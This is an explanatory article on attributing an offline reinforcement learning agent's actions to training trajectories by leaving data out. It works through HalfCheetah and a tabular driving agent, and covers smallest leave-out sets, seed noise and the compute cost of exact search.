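# Tracing a reinforcement learning agent's actions to its training trajectories by leaving data out

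## How an agent learns from recorded trajectories, and what data attribution asks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Trajectory attribution tries to explain an agent's action in a given situation by finding the recorded runs, or trajectories, whose removal from the training data would have produced an agent that acts differently there. For decades, statisticians have left out data to see what changes. Reinforcement learning complicates this approach because experience recorded in one situation can affect what the agent does in a very different one.

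### A simulated runner

The example throughout is HalfCheetah, a standard test problem. Farama's *Half Cheetah*, the simulator's documentation page, describes a two-dimensional robot with a front leg and a back leg, whose task is to run forward as fast as possible. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives the *state*, 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints, and how fast all of these are changing. It responds with an *action*, six torques between −1 and 1, one each for the thigh, shin and foot of both legs. The simulator then returns a *reward*, which is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort (a tenth of the sum of the squared torques, so never more than 0.6). An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, even if the cheetah lands on its back, so recordings can contain a good deal of floundering.

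A *trajectory* is the ordered record of observations, actions and rewards from one such episode. The *policy* $\pi$ is the learned rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Here it is a neural network that takes in the 17 numbers and returns six torques. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) states the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

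One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then } \pi\right].$$

If a cheetah is on its back, twisting its thighs may earn no immediate reward but still have a high action value, because the twist turns it upright and it then runs.

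### Online and offline training

In online training, the agent runs its current policy, learns from what happened, and runs the updated policy to gather more experience. In offline training, the agent learns from a set of trajectories that some other policy has already produced, and it has no access to the environment until training is over. Levine and colleagues give medicine as one example of where this is useful. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and how the patients fared.

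The usual HalfCheetah recordings come from *D4RL*, a public collection that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) assembled for testing offline methods. To make the "medium" dataset, they trained a policy online with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, stopped training early and recorded a million steps of the policy running. The "random" dataset holds a million steps from an untrained network. "Medium-replay" holds all the agent's experience from training up to the medium level, and "medium-expert" combines a million steps each of medium and expert running. The medium set, 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, still serves as a benchmark in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026).

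*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists a reference return of about −280 per episode for a random policy and 12,135 for an expert. Since the reward nearly equals speed, the expert averages a little over 12 metres a second. The medium policy performs about a third as well as the expert.

### How a critic and a policy learn from a fixed dataset

Many offline methods are *actor-critic* methods, which train two networks together: a critic, which estimates action values, and an actor, which is the policy. Levine and colleagues give the general algorithm, which reduces to a short loop without data collection.

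First, draw a batch of recorded steps, each consisting of a state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For each step compute a target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and adjust the critic so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $y$. Then take a batch of states from the dataset, sample actions for them from the current policy, and shift the policy towards those actions that the critic rates above average. Repeat many times; Fu and colleagues ran 500,000 training steps.

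Very little of the critic's target comes from the recording. The recorded reward covers one step, and the rest is the critic's own estimate of the value of taking the current policy's action at the next state. That action may not appear anywhere in the data. In this basic method, the policy learns from the recorded actions only through the critic, rather than by copying them.

Offline learning is hard because a fixed dataset can't correct the critic's mistakes about actions it doesn't contain. If the critic overrates a violent set of torques that appears in no recording, the policy drifts towards those torques. An online agent would try them, fall over and learn that they were bad. In tests by Fu and colleagues, plain SAC trained offline on the medium dataset scored −4.3, on a scale where 0 is the random policy and 100 the expert. Imitating the recorded actions scored 36.1. The best offline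 method they tried on that dataset, an actor-critic with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, scored 46.3.

### A trajectory can matter where it never went

The critic's estimate at each state builds on its estimates at later states, so the agent's action in one state can depend on data from other states. An invented example with three trajectories and $\gamma = 0.9$ shows how.

In trajectory 1, the cheetah lies on its back (state A), kicks, earns no reward, rolls onto its belly (state B) and stays there. In trajectory 2, it wriggles at A instead, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a state C from which it can expect a further 2. In trajectory 3, it starts in B, gets up and runs, which makes B worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic values kicking at A at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and wriggling at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the trained agent kicks. Retraining without trajectory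 3 changes this action, even though that trajectory never passes through A. The only remaining recording of B shows the cheetah lying still, so B and kicking at A are both worth 0, and the agent wriggles.

Fu and colleagues call the ability behind this *stitching*. An agent can combine one recording that goes from A to B with another that goes from B to C to form a route from A to C. An agent that only imitated the recorded actions at A would have no use for trajectory 3.

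Two trajectories in a real HalfCheetah dataset will hardly ever pass through exactly the same state, which is a list of 17 numbers, so the networks join trajectories by giving similar outputs for similar states. Distant data has a second way to affect the policy's actions, because all states share one set of network weights. A training step on a stretch of clean running can shift, perhaps only slightly, the torques that the policy gives for a cheetah on its back.

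The first route is easy to see in an agent too simple to have the second. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated driving agent that stores its action values in a lookup table, with one entry per state and action, and reran its learning with chosen experiences left out. They looked for bad experiences, such as leaving the road, that would make the agent switch to a particular alternative action if they, or in some cases just their penalties, were omitted. They found such experiences for 46 decisions. In 15 of these, the experiences came from the state the alternative leads to, not the state where the agent made its choice. They searched only the state where the agent made its choice and the states one action away, so the figure doesn't measure how much further such dependence reaches.

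### What data attribution asks

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) frames training-data attribution as a counterfactual question: what would happen if we did not have this training point? *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to attribute it to, and how to measure those units' influence on the behaviour. For the cheetah, the behaviour could be the six torques in a chosen state, the units could be whole trajectories, and the measure could be how much retraining the agent without a given trajectory changes those torques.

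Explanations in reinforcement learning typically use trajectories as the unit of training data. *TREX* (2026) attributes this to the fact that an agent's decision usually results from a sequence of past experiences. A single step of running means little without the steps around it, whereas a photograph in an image classifier's training set can be understood alone. Using trajectories is still a convention, and the driving study above used individual steps.

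A more familiar kind of explanation examines the agent's input instead of its training data. *Saliency* methods mark the parts of the current observation to which the agent's output is most sensitive. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to agents that play Atari video games. They disturbed the screen image one small patch at a time, measured how much the policy and the value estimate changed, and showed the results as a coloured map over the image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other versions that use gradients or the attention weights inside the network.

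Applied to HalfCheetah, a saliency method might indicate that the torques depend mostly on the tilt of the body and the angle of the back thigh. That can be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why training produced a policy that responds to tilt in this way, or identify which recordings to examine if the response is a bad one. Koh and Liang make the same distinction between explaining a prediction in terms of the model and explaining where the model came from. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that both kinds of explanation rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The practical difference is that perturbing an input requires one more pass through the network, while perturbing the training data requires, in principle, training the model again.

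The counterfactual comes from regression diagnostics. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to work on outliers in linear models, including a 1977 paper by the statistician R. Dennis Cook. The direct approach in that work was to refit the model once for each data point, leaving that point out. The resulting change is the *leave-one-out effect*. Koh and Liang brought the idea into deep learning in 2017 with influence functions, a tool from 1970s robust statistics that uses derivatives instead of retraining to estimate the effect of removing data.

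Two things complicate the question: chance in training, and agents that collect their own data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed of a training run can change a data point's influence considerably. Since the cheetah's torques are continuous, two training runs on identical data will also rarely produce exactly the same torques. A change after removal is therefore informative only if it is larger than a new seed would have caused. When the agent collects its own data, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Snapshot of Influence*, each record both updates the policy and, through the updated policy, affects which data come next. "What if the agent had not seen this?" can then mean that the later data stay as they were or that they change too. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that the two readings coincide for a fixed dataset, which is a good reason to begin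 with offline agents.

### Explaining a single action

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, were the first to ask this question about an agent's individual actions. They aimed to find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data changes the agent's behaviour at a given state. That search is infeasible for a dataset like HalfCheetah, so they removed clusters of similar trajectories instead.

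They describe their paper as the first, to the best of their knowledge, on explanation by data attribution in reinforcement learning, which is a little too broad. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) had already searched for recorded steps whose removal would strongly change an estimate of how well a policy performs. But that estimate is a single score for the whole policy, so it doesn't explain why the policy takes a particular action in a particular state.

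One case from Deshmukh and colleagues shows the method's appeal. In a certain position, their HalfCheetah agent chose torques of 0.95, 0.92 and −0.84 for the back leg and −0.96, −0.97 and −0.09 for the front. Hardly anyone can interpret those numbers. The method returned three segments of training data, each 25 steps (1.25 simulated seconds) long, in which the cheetah gets up from the floor, which anyone can understand. However, "getting up from the floor" is the researchers' own description of what they saw in the frames. The agent was also trained offline with SAC, which did worse than random on the medium data in D4RL, so it is unclear how competent the explained behaviour was.

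Users want different things from such an answer. A developer who is debugging wants something to act on. Irfan and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes and steers left at a junction instead of driving straight on. The developer would want to know whether it learned this from an earlier straight run that left the road or from the penalty that followed. Hu and colleagues used influence estimates during training to delete the records estimated to be most harmful, which improved their agents. An auditor wants to know whether the data behind a result can be trusted. Gottesman and colleagues designed their method for this purpose, with clinical experts examining the influential steps, and tried it on intensive care records.

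Deshmukh and colleagues also expect people to trust an agent's suggestions more in critical settings, such as surgery, if they can look at the trajectories responsible. This use depends most on the counterfactual being true. A developer who gets the wrong trajectory will delete it, retrain, see the same behaviour and lose some time, but a surgeon will not retrain the agent. A recording that resembles the present case can look convincing to the surgeon whether or not removing it would have changed the agent's action.

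## The smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes an action

Deshmukh and colleagues describe their target in words and then move on to approximating it. In symbols, let $D$ be the training dataset, a collection of trajectories, and let $A$ be the training procedure, which takes a dataset and returns a policy. Then $A(D)(s)$ is the action that the trained agent takes in state $s$. For a set $S$ of trajectories, write $D \setminus S$ for what remains of the dataset without them. A *smallest leave-out set* for the state $s$ is a solution of

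$$\min_{S \subseteq D} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(D \setminus S)(s) \neq A(D)(s).$$

An agent trained from scratch without $S$ acts differently at $s$, and removing any smaller set would not change the action at $s$.

The procedure $A$ has to specify everything about training except the data, including how long it lasts. If ten of 1,000 trajectories are removed, the new agent could still train for 500,000 steps and see each remaining trajectory slightly more often, or it could stop one per cent earlier. Both choices are reasonable, but they could lead to different sets. The definition also leaves the remaining trajectories unchanged, which suits an offline agent. Each set is specific to one state, so the set for a cheetah on its back can be quite different from the set for one in mid-stride. There may be no such set if the agent would take the same action whatever it had trained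 on.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, apply the same definition to binary text classifiers. One of their classifiers wrongly labelled a positive film review as negative. According to their search, removing a single training review would have changed the label. That training review was negative and had little in common with the misclassified one except that both mentioned sex and drugs. They suggest that a person affected by such a decision could contest it by arguing that the training example was irrelevant.

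### A choice between two actions

The definition is easiest to follow for an agent without a neural network. Suppose each trajectory records one action, "right" or "left", and the return (total reward) that followed. The agent picks the action with the higher mean return, and never picks an action with no remaining trajectories. "Right" has returns of 10, 10 and 1, and "left" has 5 and 5.

| Removed | Mean for "right" | Mean for "left" | Choice |
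|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | 5 | right |
| one 10 | 5.5 | 5 | right |
| the 1 | 10 | 5 | right |
| one 5 | 7 | 5 | right |
| both 10s | 1 | 5 | left |
| both 10s and one 5 | 1 | 5 | left |
| both 10s and both 5s | 1 | no data | right |

Removing any single trajectory leaves the action unchanged, even though the agent goes right only because of the two 10s. When one 10 is removed, the other is enough to keep the agent going right, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero on the action. Testing the trajectories one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered. Of the ten possible pairs, the two 10s are the only pair whose removal changes the action, so they are the smallest leave-out set.

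The last row shows that a larger removal can undo the change a smaller one produced. Removing the two 10s makes the agent go left, but removing the 5s as well makes it go right again. So if a developer deletes a whole folder of suspicious recordings, retrains and sees the same action as before, the folder may still contain a handful of recordings that would have changed the action if the developer had deleted only those.

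The means show how badly single effects can add up. Removing one 10 lowers the mean for "right" by 1.5, while removing both lowers it by 6, four times as much. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version of this for linear regression, of which a plain average is the simplest case. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of a data point, removing all of them has

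$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $h$ is the point's *leverage*, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. In an average of three numbers each has a leverage of 1/3, and with $c = 2$ the formula gives 4. The ratio has no upper limit, since it grows without bound as $h$ approaches $1/c$. They call this amplification, and they also prove that the reverse can happen. Two points can each push a prediction the same way when removed alone, yet removing both has less effect than removing one of them. Picking the items with the largest single effects can therefore miss the most influential group, even when every single effect is exactly right.

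Redundancy also causes problems in practice. In an experiment in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), classifiers were trained on a few hundred to a few thousand images chosen from a pool of 5,000. Those trained on the images with the highest individual influence scores did worse than those trained on a random selection, because the high-scoring images were too similar.

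### Several answers, and sets that are merely minimal

If the returns of "right" are instead 9, 9 and 0, their mean is 6. Removing either 9 lowers it to 4.5, below the 5 of "left". There are therefore two smallest leave-out sets of one trajectory each, and the definition doesn't favour either. An explanation that names only one of them is correct but gives an incomplete picture of the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several distinct sets may exist for one prediction, and that this would make the prediction harder to contest.

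A *minimum* set has the fewest trajectories whose removal changes the action. Removing a *minimal* set changes the action, but removing only some of its members doesn't. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than a minimum set. Suppose "right" has returns of 9, 7, 7 and 0, with a mean of 5.75, and "left" has the same two 5s. Removing the 9 lowers the mean for "right" to about 4.7, so the 9 alone is a minimum set. Removing one 7 leaves a mean of about 5.3, which doesn't change the action, but removing both lowers it to 4.5, so the two 7s are a minimal set.

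Search methods usually find something closer to a minimal set, because checking that no member is superfluous is much easier than checking every smaller set in the dataset. But putting the members back one at a time, and seeing the original action return each time, doesn't prove that a set is minimal. Larger removals can undo the effect of smaller ones, so the set might still contain a much smaller set whose removal also changes the action.

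Small sets can sometimes be ruled out without a search. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is designed to protect offline agents against tampering with the training data. It divides the trajectories into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and lets the policies vote on the action. Each trajectory belongs to only one group, so removing $K$ trajectories can change at most $K$ votes. Suppose 30 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to steer left. If seven of the 30 switch to steering left, braking still wins by 23 to 22, so changing the action requires removing at least eight trajectories. The guarantee holds only if the agent chooses from a finite list of actions and retraining on an unchanged group gives the same policy. It applies to the voting policy and does not cover an ordinary agent trained on all the data at once.

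### Actions that vary continuously

Removing any trajectory will change a HalfCheetah agent's torques, at least in the later decimal places. If every change counts, each trajectory by itself is a smallest set whose removal changes the action, so finding such a set does not explain the action.

The obvious repair is to require a change of a certain size. With a distance $d$ between actions and a threshold $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes

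$$d\big(A(D \setminus S)(s),\; A(D)(s)\big) > \varepsilon.$$

Any set that passes a high threshold also passes a lower one, so raising $\varepsilon$ can make the smallest set larger but never smaller. The answer therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues use no threshold and instead look for the removal that changes the action most. In their HalfCheetah experiment, all ten removals changed the torques, and the smallest average squared difference was about a third of the largest. This method always selects a removal, even if none of the changes would affect how the cheetah moves.

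Distance between torques is only a rough guide to behaviour. A shift of 0.3 at the back thigh might decide whether a fallen cheetah gets up but hardly matter in mid-stride. An alternative is to measure the change in action value, which is how much lower the original critic's estimate is for the new action than for the old one. Deshmukh and colleagues also computed this, and found that the actions furthest from the original usually had the lowest estimated values. But the critic is least reliable for actions that are rare in the data, and a retrained agent may well choose such actions.

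A *contrast action* avoids the need for a threshold. Irfan and colleagues explain why their car braked and steered left rather than driving straight on with the throttle open, which is what a car trained without its bad experiences did before it failed. For the cheetah, someone could choose torques $b$ that would leave it lying on its back, and count a removal only if the new action is closer to $b$ than to the original action. The result depends on the choice of $b$, but a person can understand and argue about why the agent took one action rather than another more easily than about a threshold of 0.2.

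Contrasts are also useful for discrete actions. The driving agent has nine combinations of steering and pedals, so "a different action" could mean any of the other eight. For one of the 47 decisions they examined, Irfan and colleagues found a removal that changed the agent's action but none that changed it to the contrast.

### When training again changes the action anyway

So far $A$ has been a fixed rule that turns a dataset into one policy. In real training, the networks' initial weights and the order of the batches are random, so the action at $s$ may change even when no trajectory is removed.

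This problem can be large in image classifiers. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small networks with and without each training image, ten times each, and kept the last five snapshots of every run. They then tested whether leaving the image out changed the error on a given test image by more than chance would. The average p-value was 0.69 with 500 training photographs and random initial weights, and 0.33 with 150 images of handwritten digits. The usual standard for ruling out chance is a p-value under 0.05, so for most pairs of training and test images, the effect of leaving one image out could not be distinguished from random variation in training.

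When every run started from the same initial weights and only the batches varied, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for the digits, the easier case, but was still 0.49 for the photographs. Replacing the two-layer network with a vision transformer, a more complex type, raised the digits' average to 0.79. A minority of pairs showed stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for such pairs.

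The photograph result is also relevant to the cheetah experiment. Deshmukh and colleagues rightly gave all their retrained policies the same initial weights and settings as the original, but leaving out data also changes which batches the agent sees. The photograph result shows that batches alone can produce enough variation to hide a real effect or to look like one. They report no control in which they retrained on the unchanged data with a different random seed. Removing a trajectory, or a whole cluster of them, may well have a clearer effect than removing a photograph because more data is removed, but only that control can settle whether it does.

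With chance in the picture, "removing $S$ changes the action" becomes a statement about probabilities. Write $\omega$ for the random seed and $a$ for the action of the agent under explanation. A reasonable condition is

$$\Pr_\omega\big[d(A(D \setminus S, \omega)(s), a) > \varepsilon\big] \;-\; \Pr_\omega\big[d(A(D, \omega)(s), a) > \varepsilon\big] \;\geq\; \delta.$$

The second probability is the same-data control. Suppose that, after removing $S$, nine of ten retrained cheetahs give clearly different torques. If only one in ten does so after retraining on the full data, $S$ is a good explanation. If eight in ten do, the original torques were largely due to the random seed, and no set of trajectories can explain much about them. Intermediate results need more runs. If the counts are six in ten and three in ten, chance alone produces a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

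The control also has to include as many retrainings as the search. Someone who tries ten removals and reports the one that changed the action most should compare it with the largest change among ten retrainings on unchanged data, because the largest of ten random changes will be bigger than a typical one.

Averaging is a common way to reduce the noise. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the *expected* leave-one-out effect, the average difference over many retrainings with and without the item, and notes that the noise often overshadows the effect of a single item. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, calling leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Removing an item shifts the whole distribution of possible models, but when the dataset is large, the shift is so small that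 it takes many runs to detect.

They also show that an average can miss some effects of removing data. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly, but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Something similar could happen to the cheetah. Without a certain trajectory, half of the retrained agents might kick a leg one way and half the other, so that the average torque stays the same even though every agent behaves differently than before. The condition above would detect this, because it counts how often the action changes rather than how far it changes on average.

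Work on tampering can also treat the action as random. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) extend that work to agents whose training includes deliberate noise. They certify that an agent's action in a state stays the same with at least a stated probability after someone changes up to $r$ trajectories.

### Does such a set explain the action?

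If the search succeeds and the controls support its result, the trajectories in $S$ were necessary for the action, given all the other data and the way the agent trained. They may not have been sufficient.

The three-trajectory cheetah from the previous section shows the difference. Trajectory 3, in which the cheetah gets up from its belly and runs, is a smallest leave-out set for the decision to kick while on its back. But an agent trained on trajectory 3 alone would never have seen a cheetah on its back and would have no reason to kick. Trajectory 1 is also a smallest leave-out set, since without it the agent has no record of kicking. Unlike the two 9s, which were interchangeable, each of these trajectories supplies a different part of the reason, so a fair explanation would show both.

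The search for small sets also works best for actions that few recordings support. If "right" had a hundred recordings, all with returns of 10, the smallest leave-out set would be all hundred, because any one left in would keep the mean at 10. The better the evidence for an action, the longer and less readable this kind of explanation becomes. The sets that Yang and colleagues found averaged between 134 and 569 texts, depending on the task and the classifier, although a search that relies on estimates may miss smaller ones. They also found small sets for some predictions that the classifier had made with high confidence, so the size of the set gives a user information that the confidence score doesn't.

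A set can also be small because the agent barely preferred the action it chose. Irfan and colleagues report that many of their car's choices on the full driving task were nearly ties. The median gap between the two best action values was 0.009, on a scale where reaching the goal earns 50. They warn that these near-ties may partly explain why their groups of experiences were small. It would be sensible to report the gap along with the set.

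Finally, removing a trajectory does not show which part of it mattered, because its states, actions and rewards are all removed together. Irfan and colleagues ran a finer test on one of the driving decisions, in which the car preferred braking and steering left to driving straight on by a margin of 6.14 in action value. Leaving out one earlier experience, in which the car had driven straight on and left the road, changed the margin to −1.49, reversing the preference. When they kept the experience and deleted only the penalty for leaving the road, the car still preferred to brake and steer left, by 0.48. The penalty accounted for most of the margin, but the car would have made the same choice without it, because the experience also recorded that the episode ended there, with no further reward to come.

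For 26 of the decisions, the log also contained ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the contrast action in the same state. Removing those changed the choice in six cases, so bad experiences were not the only ones that mattered. A search limited to one kind of data can find only explanations of that kind, even when removing another kind would also change the action.

Instead of removing training examples, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set to relabel. They could always flip a simple classifier's prediction by relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples. Relabelling is the stronger intervention because it turns evidence for a decision into evidence against it. In the first example with "right" and "left", removing one trajectory with a return of 10 leaves the choice unchanged, but changing that return to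 0 lowers the mean for "right" to 3.7, and the agent goes left.

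## What the exact search takes: a small driving agent and a large control dataset

An exact search has to retrain the agent many times, leaving out some of the records each time, and distinguish the effect of the missing records from chance. Irfan and colleagues can do both with little computation because their driving agent keeps its action values in a table and they logged every change to it.

### Replaying a driving agent's training

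In the full task, the car drives a 232-metre loop in a simulator, with four right-turn junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who usually crosses. It chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds. The state has seven coarse features, such as speed, position in the lane and the gap to the next object, so there are few enough states for a table. The reward is mainly progress in metres, with a bonus of 50 at the goal. Leaving the road carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. Lesser faults, such as a corner of the car crossing into the oncoming lane, carry a penalty of 1.

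After each step, the agent adjusts one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the target, which has the same form as the critic's but uses the best next action. If the episode has ended, the target is the reward alone. The step size $\alpha$ is $n^{-0.6}$ at the entry's $n$-th update, so the first update replaces the entry's starting value with the target, and the hundredth moves the entry about 6% of the way to the target.

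To find out what the agent would have learned without certain experiences, Irfan and colleagues restore the initial table and replay the log in its original order, skipping those updates. They recompute every target from the new table, so omitting an update also affects later updates that depend on it. Replaying the complete log reproduces the original table exactly. This makes the same-data control trivial, because the action never changes when nothing is left out, and any change must come from the omission.

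The replay can also keep an update and cancel only its penalty. Irfan and colleagues first applied each change to all the bad experiences at once, meaning every update that carried a safety or task event such as leaving the road. In the last part of training, these made up 75,614 of 344,627 updates. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts, but neither the agent without the bad experiences nor the agent without their penalties ever reached it. In an earlier training stage, a loop without obstacles, the original agent succeeded from all 40 starts, the agent without the bad experiences from 27, and the agent without the penalties from only 9. Cancelling the penalty for driving off the road is apparently worse than removing the experience, because the agent still collects the ordinary reward for the metres it covered on the way.

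If an agent stores its values in a table, an entry that loses all its updates keeps its starting value, which no data support. The agent's action after a removal can therefore depend on the initial values the programmer chose. In a toy problem where an agent walks along a cliff, the trained value of stepping towards the edge from the start was −109. Training without the falls left that value at its initial 0, and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out.

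### The smallest group for one decision

Irfan and colleagues chose which decisions to explain from the edited agents' failures. In 143 test drives, the original agent reached the goal and an edited agent failed. In 140 of these, the original would have acted differently at some point in the failing agent's last two seconds. They took the last such moment as the decision to explain and the failing agent's action as the contrast action. Merging repeats left 47 decisions.

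For each, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that changes the choice when the replay omits it. If the failing agent was the one without penalties, they looked for the smallest group that changes the choice when the replay cancels the group's penalties. Even here they could not try every group, because the 75,614 bad updates form about 2.9 billion pairs, and at a tenth of a second per replay the pairs alone would take nine years. They tested only groups a person might think of: the bad experiences in that state, or in the states the two actions lead to, grouped by action and type of event or by training episode.

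All 47 searches found a group of experiences that changed the choice when left out, and in 46 of them the choice changed to the contrast action. A single experience was enough for 25 of the decisions, so the median group size was one.

One of them was the decision, described earlier, to brake and steer left at a junction. The agent reversed it when the replay left out a single instance of driving off the road, in training episode 435. That instance had lowered the value of going straight on from 41.65 to 32.53. In all, it moved the margin by 7.63 in favour of braking. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of this, and the ordinary reward and the end of the episode account for the other 1.97.

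As a control, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random from those away from the decision, and the agent's choice never changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most entries in a table have no connection to a given state, so almost any method that selected experiences near the decision would pass. Irfan and colleagues say they expected the result. Removing random experiences near the decision would have been a harder test.

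They also checked whether the changed decisions affect the driving. In nine drives, the failing agent drove up to the decision and the original agent then took over, reaching the goal in three. When the agent without the explaining experiences took over instead, it failed in all nine. In the six drives where the original agent failed to reach the goal, the car was one to four steps from leaving the road, too late to recover.

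"Smallest" here means smallest among the groups tested. The search never tested ordinary, unpenalised updates, or a pair combining one bad experience at the junction with another 50 metres further on. Each stage of training started from the previous stage's table, and the replay starts there too, so an explanation can never include an experience from an earlier stage.

The agent had little basis for some of the explained choices. Besides the many near-ties, four of the 47 were exact ties that the agent broke by taking the first action on its list, and in five the chosen action's entry had never been updated. Most of the explained states also lie off the trained agent's usual route, which passed through them in only 38 of the 140 cases. Because Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, nobody knows whether a similar accident would explain the decision of a second car, trained the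 same way, at the junction.

The replay also leaves the rest of the log unchanged. If the car had never left the road in episode 435, it would have explored differently afterwards, and the rule-based teacher that sometimes took over would have stepped in at other moments. The exact answers measure the effect of editing a fixed log, which is the right thing to measure for an offline agent. For a car that gathered its own data, one could also ask how the later episodes would have changed.

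### Counting the removals for HalfCheetah

On the medium HalfCheetah dataset, an exact search would remove each of the 1,000 trajectories in turn, then each pair, then each group of three, and stop at the first size for which some removal changes the action. Nobody knows that size beforehand. There are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and $2^{1000}$ subsets in total, a number with 302 digits. Splitting the trajectories into 25-step segments, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, gives 40,000 items and about 800 million pairs.

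Training runs have become much faster. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, timed a million updates on the medium-expert HalfCheetah data with a single L40S graphics processor (GPU). TD3-BC, an actor-critic method that also pulls the policy towards the recorded actions, took 42.5 minutes in CORL, a widely used library, and 3.1 minutes in their own code, which compiles the whole training loop with JAX. A variant of SAC with several critics went from 98.8 minutes to 7.7. The medium dataset is half the size but takes about as long, because training time depends on the number of updates. Fu and colleagues used 500,000 updates, which would take roughly half as long.

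Each removal also needs several training runs because training is noisy. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs needed to estimate one leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With ten runs per removal, which is a modest number, the search takes the following GPU-hours.

| Removed | Number of removals | At 3.1 minutes a run | At 42.5 minutes a run |
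|---|---|---|---|
| one trajectory | 1,000 | 517 | 7,083 |
| two trajectories | 499,500 | 258,000 | 3.5 million |
| three trajectories | 166 million | 86 million | 1.2 billion |
| one segment | 40,000 | 20,700 | 283,000 |
| two segments | 800 million | 413 million | 5.7 billion |

Removing each trajectory in turn and retraining takes three weeks on one GPU, or about a day on twenty. This is now feasible for a simple agent, and it only has to be done once. Because each retrained policy gives an action in every state, the same 10,000 runs can be used to explain what the cheetah does on its back, in mid-stride or in any other state.

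Testing every pair would be a much larger project, but a conceivable one. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets to compare offline methods, which took nearly a million GPU-hours. They trained only a third as many policies as there are pairs, but their runs averaged about six hours each. With the fast code, ten runs for every pair would take roughly a quarter of the GPU-hours they used, and ten runs for every triple would take 86 times as many as they used.

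Fast code has therefore moved the limit from one trajectory to two. It is about fourteen times faster, but moving from single trajectories to pairs multiplies the number of removals by 500, and moving to triples multiplies it by another 333. Training many agents at once on the same GPU could speed up the search further. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners, trained one agent in 8 minutes 22 seconds and 300 with different seeds in 126 minutes, or 25 seconds each. If this also made offline training twenty times faster, pairs would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, which many laboratories could manage, but triples would still take over four million. The gain may well be smaller, since those agents learned online in a small grid game, and a larger network can fully use a GPU by itself.

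The exact search is even less practical for larger agents. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), agents with 18 million parameters that learn a predictive model of their environment from images took between 8 and 15 hours a run. At ten hours a run, even removing 1,000 trajectories one at a time, with ten repeats each, would take 100,000 GPU-hours.

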